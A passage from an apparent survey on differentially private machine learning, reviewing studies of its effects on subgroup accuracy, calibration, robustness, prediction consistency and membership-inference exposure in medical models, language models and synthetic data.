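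A third limit is that the team compared private models with non-private ones of similar accuracy. The X-ray models were close in accuracy anyway, but the choice made a large difference when the team trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8, the private model was 81% accurate overall, and its accuracy varied more between classes than that of a fully trained non-private model, which was 93% accurate. When the team stopped non-private training early, at about 80% accuracy, the resulting model did about as badly on its worst class as the private model did on its own.

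Comparison with the early-stopped model suggests that much of the disparity accompanies lower accuracy in general. But for someone deciding whether to require privacy, the right comparison is with the fully trained model, because that is the realistic alternative.

Matching overall accuracy did not remove the harm to very small classes either. When the team cut the training photographs of cats to about 500, a tenth of the usual number, the private model never answered "cat", although it was about 75% accurate overall. Cars are easier to recognise, but after the same cut, the private model did much worse on them than a non-private model of equal overall accuracy. When the team kept a quarter or half of the photographs, neither class suffered this extra harm.

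### Radiographs from a German hospital

In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) studied 193,311 chest X-rays from the university hospital in Aachen. They pre-trained their 4.9-million-parameter network on other chest X-rays instead of photographs. AUC fell from 89.71% without private training to 87.36% at ε = 7.89 and 83.13% at ε = 0.29.

They also measured accuracy at a decision threshold, which shows how a small drop in AUC can affect patients. For signs of pneumonia in the right lung, AUC fell only from 93% to 91% at ε = 7.89, but the share of cases the model missed rose from about 14% to 19%.

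Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, with fewer than 3% of the training images, yet the model was most accurate for them. Their advantage grew from 4.0 points without privacy to 7.1 at ε = 0.29. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during the scan and have fewer other illnesses. The deficit for patients in their seventies grew from 0.4 points to 1.7, while the deficit for those over 80 shrank from 2.7 to 1.6.

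Across diagnoses, the loss of AUC was unrelated to the number of examples but tended to be larger where the non-private model already predicted less well. This suggests that difficulty matters more than example count, although the evidence is weak because there were only eight diagnoses. It agrees with the finding that models recognised reptiles and cars well from few images.

Pre-training helped the private models but made little difference to the non-private ones. According to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, under-represented groups seemed to benefit most. They had no pre-trained model for a second dataset, 1,625 abdominal CT scans used to detect pancreatic cancer. Even so, private training at ε = 8 reduced AUC only from 99.7% to 99.3%. Accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 1.5 percentage points higher than for the others at ε = 4.71, but 9.5 points lower at ε = 0.29. Each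 quarter had only 75 to 86 test patients, so one error changes its accuracy by more than a point.

The Aachen privacy guarantee applies to each image separately, but the 45,016 patients had more than four images each on average. For a patient with four images, the guarantee weakens from an ε of 7.89 to about 32 if δ is ignored. Berrada and colleagues also treated each image as a separate record.

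### Clinical models that lost most of their accuracy

Three years before these two studies, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Chasing Your Long Tails* that DP-SGD was not well suited to health care. They fine-tuned a network on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. At ε = 0.84, average AUC fell from 84% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Even at an ε of about 174,000, it was only 51%.

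An ε of 174,000 restricts almost nothing, so this collapse must come from how the team trained the model, not from the privacy guarantee. A lack of pre-training does not explain it, because this network was also pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. Rare diagnoses do not explain it either, since Berrada and colleagues' result on MIMIC-CXR also averages over 14 findings, some of them rare. Nor does the DenseNet-121 architecture by itself, because when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried it on the Aachen data, with batch normalisation replaced, performance fell only about as much as with their main network.

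The most likely remaining cause is the training settings. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a fixed pair of clipping norm and noise multiplier for each privacy level, while Berrada and colleagues adapted the whole procedure to private training. The later studies therefore show that such a collapse on chest X-rays can be avoided.

The results for intensive care are harder to dismiss. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the records of 21,877 hospital stays to predict death, a stay of more than three days, and the need for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They had no public pre-training for these tasks and about a tenth as many records as CheXpert, so the noise would be about ten times as large at the same ε and number of steps. The table shows AUC.

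| Task | Model | No privacy | ε above 100,000 | ε between 0.66 and 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| | Neural network | 79% | 59% | 53% |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| | Neural network | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| | Neural network | 88% | 86% | 68% |

Death is the rarest of these outcomes, and private models lost the most performance on it. At the strictest privacy setting, logistic regression kept about a third of its advantage over guessing for death, half for long stays and two-thirds for vasopressors. This fits the theory that private training hides rare cases. But the neural network lost 20 points on death at an ε too high to protect anyone, so poor training settings probably account for part of the loss here too.

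Private training did not widen the usual fairness gaps between Black and white patients in intensive care or between men and women in the X-rays. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the general loss of accuracy, and rightly do not treat it as a benefit.

The researchers looked for hidden harm with influence functions, which estimate how much each training record lowers or raises the model's loss on a given test patient. In the non-private model that predicted death, the records of patients who died were helpful on average, with an influence of 2.28. Under strict privacy this fell to 0.04. For Black test patients, the average influence of Black training patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, and the researchers conclude that privacy gives the majority unfair influence. The figures for race are weak support for this, because they vary far more between patients than between the non-private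 and private models, and because losing influence is not the same as losing accuracy. The average influence of white training patients on Black test patients also fell, from 0.48 to −0.40, so their records became harmful on average.

### A language model with privacy from the start

Private fine-tuning does not protect the data used in pre-training. Google therefore trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest openly released language model trained this way. They chose its training configuration using an extended version of the scaling laws from McKenna and colleagues. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences of text per step.

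The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. If seven sequences contain the same person's details, ε for that person can be as high as 14 (ignoring δ).

The model did not seem to memorise text in practice. The team took about a million samples of training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or close copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

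The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of two non-private models.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B (from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma differs most from Gemma 3 on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of particular facts. This is to be expected if private training mainly suppresses information that appears in few documents. But privacy may not explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

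Sinha and colleagues report no results by language, dialect or demographic group. The training data are mostly English, so text in other languages, and probably in less common dialects, is relatively rare. Average benchmark scores cannot show whether private training reduced performance more for speakers of those languages and dialects.

### Rare facts after private fine-tuning

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied rare knowledge directly by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 on AI topics and 231 on science were chosen because they were not in GPT-J's original training data. The researchers gave the model a title, had it write the article, and used a second language model to split the result into single claims and check them against the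 real article. The table gives the average share of correct claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On science, where many of the concepts had probably appeared elsewhere in GPT-J's training data, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement. On AI, where most of the topics were new to the model, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve it. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to add little new knowledge, though it did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pre-training.

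The private model wrote false claims where it lacked knowledge instead of leaving gaps, so readers would not necessarily notice what was missing. It spread its next-token probabilities over more candidates, which gives wrong tokens a better chance of being chosen. People who checked a sample of the better AI articles found that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, did not reveal the problem. On many science topics, the private model had lower (better) perplexity but made more false claims.

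Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only when it appeared several times, and under stricter privacy budgets the model did not learn it even at the highest frequencies they tried. At ε = 8, the definition of differential privacy could in principle allow a model to learn a fact from two sequences containing it. The failure to learn at such a budget therefore comes from DP-SGD, and a better private algorithm might avoid it.

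Ramesh and colleagues tested models on facts about topics, not on how well they work for different people. If most facts about a small language community appear in only a few documents, a private model may well get them wrong more often, but the experiments did not test this. The evidence from tweets and Reddit posts involves people, but it comes from much smaller models without public pre-training.

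### The dispute over public data

In 2024, Tramèr and colleagues criticised the practice of calling a model private when only its fine-tuning is private. Sinha and colleagues cite them and warn of a "false sense of security", because the model may already have memorised personal details from web pages, and fine-tuning does not erase those details. Anyone can try to extract them if the developer releases the model's parameters.

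Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover the pre-training data, but they do not consider this a major limitation because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available. That is reasonable for ImageNet and chest X-rays, but less convincing for their best results on ordinary photographs, which relied on JFT, Google's internal set of four billion images from public web pages. Researchers can also differ on which data they treat as public. Berrada and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR as their sensitive data, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used it as their public data.

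Tramèr and colleagues also objected that many tests of public pre-training use very similar public and private datasets, such as two sets of internet photographs. A hospital or a bank may have no public data resembling its own. Berrada and colleagues designed their X-ray experiments partly to answer this objection. The small loss of AUC after pre-training on photographs is good evidence that the public and private datasets need not be similar.

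Xu and Chen show that the benefit of pre-training has limits. They extend their analysis of a two-layer network to the case where it is pre-trained without privacy, then fine-tuned privately on data whose features are rotated by some angle. Their bound on the final loss has three parts: what remains of the loss at the start of fine-tuning, an error that shrinks with more data, and an error from privacy noise. Only the first part depends on the angle. It grows as the datasets diverge and shrinks with each training step, but each extra step requires more privacy noise. If the pre-trained network starts fine-tuning with a higher loss than a randomly initialized one would, pre-training can do worse than training from scratch.

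In one experiment, networks were pre-trained on upright images and fine-tuned on rotated ones at ε = 3. On CIFAR-10, a larger network's accuracy fell from 91% without rotation to 66% at 22.5° and 37% at 67.5°. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. The benefit of pre-training evidently shrinks as the datasets diverge. Showing that pre-training became harmful would require the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same rotated images.

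Public data may also under-represent the same groups as the private data. Xu and Chen note that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, which has 4% of the world's population, while only 3% come from China and India together. This imbalance could matter a great deal for recognising faces, clothing or homes, though it probably matters little for reading X-rays. A group that is rare in both datasets gets little help from pre-training, and DP-SGD then limits what the model can learn about it from the private records.

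The usual experiment would miss part of this harm. Researchers fine-tune the same pre-trained model with and without privacy, then subtract one version's gap between groups from the other's, so any bias that both versions inherit from the public data cancels out. To detect that bias, they would also need to compare models with different pre-training.

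## Calibration, robustness and run-to-run consistency

A private model can be accurate on average, with small gaps between subgroups, and still be unreliable. Its confidence scores may be far too high, a slight change to an image may reverse its diagnosis, or the diagnosis may depend on the random noise that DP-SGD added during training. Privacy also improves reliability in some ways, because it limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

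### Why clipping makes classifiers overconfident

Classifiers trained with DP-SGD tend to be overconfident, even when they start from a good pre-trained model. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared private and non-private training on four text tasks and three image tasks at ε = 8. Private training lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The table gives the expected calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) in percentage points. The last two columns show the private models' error after two kinds of recalibration.

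| Task | Non-private | Private | Private, temperature scaling | Private, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 7.0 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2.8 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 8.9 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 4.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 7.9 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
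| SUN397 (scenes) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 3.5 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The private MNLI model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100% but was right only 83% of the time, and this gap accounts for almost all of its calibration error.

A small example shows how clipping can cause this. Suppose a model trains on 100 patients with identical symptoms, 80 of whom are ill, and has only one parameter, a score that it converts into a probability of illness p. Each ill patient's gradient has length 1 − p and raises the score. Each well patient's gradient has length p and lowers it. Without clipping, the two sides balance when 80(1 − p) = 20p, so p settles at the correct value of 80%. With a clipping norm of 0.1, the well patients' gradients shrink to 0.1, and the balance becomes 80(1 − p) = 20 × 0.1. The model then predicts a 97.5% risk of illness. With a clipping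 norm of 0.5, it would predict 87.5%. In all three cases it classifies every patient as ill, so its accuracy does not change.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments. On artificial data, raising the clipping norm from 0.1 to 10 at the same ε greatly improved calibration and hardly affected accuracy. On MNLI, raising the clipping norm helped only slightly, but training with noise but no clipping greatly reduced the calibration error.

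Lower accuracy does not seem to explain the overconfidence. When the team stopped non-private training early to bring accuracy within one point of the private models', the non-private models were still better calibrated. Most ordinary regularisation settings also improved calibration on MNLI, but three of the eleven have identical results, including a calibration error of 18.7, which is worse than the private model's. These may be a single run entered three times, but if the figure is correct, fine-tuning without privacy can also produce a badly calibrated model.

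### What recalibration repairs

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a more flexible linear adjustment. In the private versions, the trainer uses 90% of the records to train the model with DP-SGD and the other 10% to fit the adjustment, also with DP-SGD. Each record enters only one step, so if both steps satisfy ε = 8, the whole process does too. Training the model on fewer records lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

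Recalibration reduced the private models' calibration error on all seven tasks, by a factor of about three on average. Temperature scaling without privacy noise did no better, so the noise in this step barely affects calibration. On several tasks, the recalibrated private model was better calibrated than the non-private one, but this comparison favours the private models because the non-private models were not recalibrated.

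The repair may also leave some subgroups miscalibrated, because dividing all the scores by the same number cannot correct a model that understates the risk for one group and overstates it for another. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration over whole test sets, so their results don't show whether small groups benefit as much as large ones.

The choice of network may also help. *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a network designed to recognise objects in any orientation had a Brier score about 27% lower than a standard network's on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Higher accuracy also lowers this score, and the new network was more accurate, so better calibration may account for only part of the improvement.

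### Images altered to fool a model

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model answer wrongly. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) tested whether private training makes models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with DP-SGD (ε below 5) and without it. Accuracy on unaltered images was 96.5% with DP-SGD and 99.1% without. When an attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 60.9% with DP-SGD and 80.4% without.

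The private network was also less robust to image changes that were not designed to fool it. Across 31 ordinary corruptions, such as blur and rotation, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the non-private network. The gap was largest for brightened images, where the private network scored 27.6% and the non-private network 96.7%, while one type of random speckling barely reduced the private network's accuracy. A hospital that replaced its scanner might therefore see a drop in accuracy that ordinary test data had not revealed, though results on simple digits are weak evidence about medical scans.

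*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) argues that badly chosen settings caused the earlier results. Bu and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on top of a pre-trained network, choosing the learning rate and clipping norm for either ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack. They also tried adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. The private models had ε = 2. Attack strength is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

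| Model | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| Non-private, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% |
| Private, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% |
| Non-private, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, adversarial training | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% |
| Non-private, adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% |

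The results show that private models need not be fragile. But a trainer who tunes a private model for accuracy alone, as most do, may get an extremely fragile one. When both models used adversarial training, the standard defence, the non-private model also did better at every strength in the table. Searching for robust settings on sensitive data also uses up privacy budget.

Bu and Zhang's theory suggests that the extra robustness comes with a loss of fairness. They analyse a linear classifier for two classes, one of which is more spread out and so harder to recognise. The harder class has longer gradients, which give it extra influence on training. Clipping removes that extra influence, and the decision boundary moves towards the harder class. The classifier can then perform better under attack, but it makes more errors in the harder class on unaltered inputs.

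Their practical result may also depend on training only a network's last layer. When they trained whole networks on celebrity photographs, without tuning for robustness, an attack of strength 2 reduced accuracy to about 10% or less, whether or not the training was private.

### Why apparent robustness can mislead

Many attacks use the model's gradients to decide which pixels to change. If the gradients become uninformative, these attacks fail even though others would still succeed, a problem called gradient masking. Tursynbek and colleagues found that a private network trained with high clipping norms seemed to resist strong attacks. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) reproduced the effect in one network but not in a second, and attributed it to gradient masking. In the second network, every private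 version was easier to attack than the non-private one.

Bu and Zhang tested their CIFAR-10 models with six attacks that all use gradients, so they did not completely rule out gradient masking. Masking is probably not the main explanation, however, because it would tend to stop even a strong attack from succeeding so often, and the private model's accuracy fell to about 1% at attack strength 16.

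### A theorem about irrelevant features

Xu and Chen offer a theoretical reason for fragility. In their two-layer network, they bound how much an attack can add to the test loss. If an attacker can change each input value by up to ζ, the bound is proportional to

ζ × d × (TC/m + √(Td) × s/m + √d × s₀).

Here d is the number of values in each part of the input, T is the number of training steps, C is the clipping norm and m is the number of neurons for each class. s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each step, and s₀ is that of the network's random starting parameters. The first term accounts for parameter growth from clipped gradients, and the second for growth from accumulated noise. Xu and Chen interpret the second term to mean that the network learns features unrelated to the correct label.

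The small random weights that noise leaves in a model matter more under attack than under random changes to the input. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.05, positive or negative at random, on each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14, but an attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can move it by 3.9.

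The theorem is weaker evidence than this example may suggest, because it gives only an upper limit on the loss, and part of that limit would remain without privacy noise. In the experiments on artificial data, robustness worsened for some groups but not all. On MNIST at ε = 3, adding a wide border that shrank the digits reduced accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%. Xu and Chen report no non-private figures for that test, so the test cannot show how much of the fall came from privacy.

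### When one person gets different answers

Private training draws new noise in every run, so two models trained on the same records at the same ε can give one person different answers. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, calculate how often this happens with output perturbation, which adds noise to a finished model. They consider a logistic regression that approves anyone with a score above zero. If a person's input values are scaled to have a total length of 1, then

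probability of approval = Φ(non-private score / σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z.

Suppose a non-private model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.1, which is just above the decision boundary and corresponds to a 52.5% chance of repaying. With σ = 0.4, about 60% of private models would approve the loan, and two independently trained models would disagree 48% of the time. Quadrupling ε reduces σ to 0.1, and 84% of models would then approve. If the applicant's score were 1, 99.4% of models would approve even at σ = 0.4.

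The team then trained 5,000 private models on each of several small datasets, using a method that adds noise to the training objective. For a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour in a mammography dataset, about 84% of the models classified the tumour correctly at ε = 2.5, but only 58% did at ε = 0.5. The noise was heavy because the training set had 622 records. Models trained on data from a large screening programme should vary much less at the same ε.

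Variation also differed between groups. When models predicted couples' choice of contraception from an Indonesian survey, their predictions varied more for people under 30 than for those between 30 and 40. The difference shrank at strict privacy levels, but only because nearly everyone's prediction became close to a coin toss. Disagreement, the measure used in these experiments, runs from 0% for a constant answer to 100% for a coin toss. It averaged 90% at ε = 0.5, where the models were barely useful, with an average AUC of 57.5%.

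Average disagreement between models can be low even when predictions for a few inputs are arbitrary. Among 50 networks trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.22, disagreement averaged 11% but was at least 81% for one image in twenty. More accurate private algorithms would not necessarily solve this problem. On artificial data, disagreement was 80% for some predictions, even among models with accuracy within one percentage point of the best non-private accuracy.

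How much of this variation is due to privacy depends on how much the same kind of model would vary without it. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, so its answers do not change between runs. Neural networks vary even without privacy, so privacy accounts only for the additional variation. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a random seed can determine some patients' diagnoses. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which does not study private training, finds that equally good models may disagree far less than worst-case analysis suggests.

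Some variation between models might even be desirable. If every lender used the same model, an applicant refused by one lender would be refused by all, while different models would give them further chances. Kulynych and colleagues accept this argument for lending but not for diagnosis, where patients need a consistent answer. They reject the idea that training noise works like a fair lottery, because a trained model applies one fixed rule to everyone. Updating a model can also break promises to applicants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that someone may follow advice on how to get approval, only for the updated model to refuse them.

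A hospital could train many models and refer patients to a doctor when the models' predictions disagree. But the disagreement depends on the training records, so revealing it, or even declining to answer because of it, can leak private information. Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before deployment but leave open how to do so privately.

### Language models and unfamiliar data

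Researchers know much less about these properties in large language models trained with privacy-preserving methods. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured these models' calibration or tested whether private training changes how often they refuse harmful requests.

The evidence on factual errors is better. Ramesh and colleagues found more of them after both private fine-tuning and private pre-training, and the problem was worse with pre-training. Articles written by VaultGemma contained a smaller share of correct claims than those written by the non-private Gemma models. Privately fine-tuned models also tended to repeat the same false claims, so asking a question again may not expose the error.

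Those models spread their probabilities over more possible next words, whereas the private classifiers assigned too much probability to one label. Both findings can hold, because a model can spread its probabilities over many words and still be wrong more often than those probabilities imply. But the difference is a reason not to assume that overconfidence in classifiers carries over to models that write text.

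Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about performance on unfamiliar data, using RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. They trained it on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. The private model was right 52% of the time, close to guessing, and the non-private model 67%, although their accuracy on MNLI differed by less than 4 points. A possible reason is that few training examples contradict the superficial cues, and DP-SGD weakens the influence of rare examples. On science questions, however, the two models were almost equally accurate, and after training on QQP the private model did slightly better on a new set of paraphrases.

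### Similar behaviour on training and test data

One advantage of private models is that their behaviour on training data is a good guide to their behaviour on new data. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych and colleagues proved a limit on how much the two can differ, which also supports their importance-sampling algorithm. The limit applies to many measures besides accuracy, including robustness to corrupted images and adversarial examples. It is weak for small subgroups, but a separate result covers their average accuracy, and another covers calibration.

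The theorem helps an auditor because problems that would appear in use should already be visible in the training data. It does not guarantee that the model behaves well. Zhang and colleagues found that a private model's calibration error was high, and nearly the same, on training and test data. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data, so it does not apply if a hospital starts treating different patients.

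Kulynych and colleagues also used the idea without a formal privacy guarantee. Adding noise to gradients reduced overfitting in adversarial training, where models often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. A developer who wants only this benefit may therefore not need to accept all the drawbacks of differential privacy.

### Protection against corrupted records

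The limit on what a private model can learn from a few similar records also limits the harm a few false or mistaken records can do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misdiagnosing a certain patient. At ε = 1, three forged records can raise that chance to at most 20%, but with five the limit is over 99%. At ε = 8, the guarantee does not help even against a single forged record.

DP-SGD may protect better than these worst-case figures suggest, because clipping limits how much a forged record can affect each training step. Bu and Zhang cite experiments by Hong and colleagues (2020) and Yang and colleagues (2022) in which private training made models more resistant to poisoned data. Tursynbek and colleagues describe a related method from Du and colleagues, who train a model privately and flag the records with the highest loss, because a private model does not fit unusual records closely.

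DP-SGD protects against forged records through the same mechanism that harms rare cases. It cannot distinguish a forged record from the only genuine record of a rare disease, so it limits the influence of both. A filter based on high loss may also flag both for removal.

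## Attack tests: whose records synthetic data and private models expose

Private training tends to reduce a model's accuracy most for people with unusual records. These people also have the most to gain from it, because their records are the easiest to detect in an ordinary model or synthetic dataset. Researchers can measure how much protection they get by using membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

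### Outliers in synthetic tables

Suppliers often present synthetic data as anonymous because no artificial record corresponds to a real person. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested this claim on hospital records from Texas and on the Adult income data. Their attacker sees one synthetic dataset and knows what kind of generator produced it. To find out whether a particular patient was in the real data, the attacker trains copies of the generator on similar data, with and without that patient's record. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of output by their summary statistics.

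They score the result as

privacy gain = 1 − (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

At a gain of 1, the attacker can only guess whether the patient was in the real data, and at 0, the synthetic data expose this as fully as the real data would.

Each real dataset held 1,000 records. Stadler and colleagues attacked five records chosen at random and five outliers with rare categories or extreme values, such as very high hospital charges. They used three generators without DP: one that samples every column independently, a Bayesian network, and CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables.

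The random records had gains close to 1. With the simplest summary statistics, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 under all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 under CTGAN, so it was almost as exposed as if the hospital had published the real records. Even independent sampling of columns left one Adult outlier with a gain below 0.32. Which record was most exposed depended on the generator and the statistics the attacker used, so a data holder could not have predicted it.

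Stadler and colleagues then tested two generators with DP at ε = 0.1: PrivBayes, a private Bayesian network, and PATE-GAN, which uses PATE to train a generative adversarial network. The guarantee implies a gain above 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The software had read the range of each numerical column and the possible categories from the real data without adding noise, so a patient with the highest bill changed the range of bills in the synthetic data. When the researchers supplied ranges and categories separately, most outliers received the guaranteed protection, but the synthetic data became much less accurate.

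### The dispute over older anonymisation

Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with an older procedure, described by NHS England, that merges detailed categories, removes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers and enforces k-anonymity, under which every record shares its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. With k = 10, two of the five Texas outliers had gains of at least 0.8, probably because the procedure tends to delete such records. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. Those three had gains of at least 0.48 with synthetic data from the Bayesian network, and higher gains with data from PrivBayes.

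That protection made the data less useful. Classifiers that predicted a patient's risk of death were 72.2% accurate when trained on real data, 70.5% on the anonymised data, 68.0% on output from the Bayesian network and 62.0% on output from PrivBayes at ε = 10. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods and are less predictable.

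Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, dispute both the attack and the comparison. They point out that the samples without the target happened to contain no other outliers, so the attacker could succeed by detecting any outlier, not the target in particular. When they put a different outlier into each of these samples, false positives rose and the attack became much weaker.

This objection is partly right, since a real attacker would encounter other people with high bills. However, Sarmin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker on data containing such people. Their result shows that the original attack fails when such people are present, but a retrained attacker might do better.

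They also attribute the apparent failure of DP to the missing outliers. That explanation does not work, because DP must hold for any two datasets that differ by one record, however unusual the record is. The attack game replaces one record with another, which counts as two changes, but at ε = 0.1 the gain should still be about 0.9 or more. A better explanation is that the software reads ranges from the real data.

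Sarmin and colleagues make a stronger objection to the comparison, which is that Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before anonymising the data but not before fitting the generators. When Sarmin and colleagues capped them for every method, at least one generator on each of three datasets had a better trade-off between privacy and utility than k-anonymity. On the Texas data, classifiers trained on the Bayesian network's output were 72% accurate, compared with 64% to 68% for k-anonymity, and the measured attack advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) was also mostly lower.

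They report an attack advantage of 0.75 for PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, which casts doubt on those privacy measurements because DP allows at most about 0.05, or 0.10 if one record replaces another. Either the software leaks, or the attack detects a difference other than membership between the two sets of records. Capping also removes the extreme charges that made the five outliers stand out, so the new tests provide little evidence about synthetic data that keep those values.

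### Why averages and distance checks miss exposed people

Testing every record takes a lot of computation. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) needed 1.5 to 6 hours per record, or up to 250 days for a dataset of 1,000 records. Auditors therefore attack only a few records, and the result can depend on which ones they choose.

Meeus and colleagues propose choosing the records with the greatest average distance to their five nearest neighbours in the real data. They compared this rule with three others on a sample of the 2011 UK census and on Adult, using the Bayesian network and Synthpop, which generates one column at a time with decision trees. The table shows the attack's average AUC over ten records, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

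| Choice of records | Census, Synthpop | Census, Bayesian network | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely combination, treating columns as independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Far from neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

An audit of random census records would make the Bayesian network look nearly safe, even though the attack works well against the most isolated people. If the attack had an AUC of 0.86 for ten people in 1,000 and 0.54 for everyone else, the average would be only 0.543.

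Stadler and colleagues argue that checks on the distance from synthetic to real records also severely underestimate risk. Their attacks work without a near-copy of a real record, because one person can change the statistics of the whole synthetic dataset. If a single patient has a bill of $2 million, the generator may produce several artificial patients with bills above $1 million. None has to resemble the real patient in age, diagnosis or district, so the dataset can pass the distance check and yet reveal that someone with an enormous bill was in the real data.

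### Classifiers trained on synthetic images

Some developers keep their synthetic data private and release only a model trained on it. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, to test whether this protects the original records. They attacked deliberately mislabelled images, which stand in for the most vulnerable records because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it.

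The synthetic methods in the table make their images in different ways. In knowledge distillation, a teacher model trained on the private photographs guides a generator of artificial images, and a student model is trained to match the teacher's outputs on those images. In the diffusion method, an image generator fine-tuned on the private photographs makes a new version of each one with the same label. Dataset distillation, in the version shown, starts with a small set of public images and adjusts them until training on them has a similar effect to training on the private photographs.

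| Training method | Test accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 100% |
| Knowledge distillation | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy | 90.4% | 9.3% |
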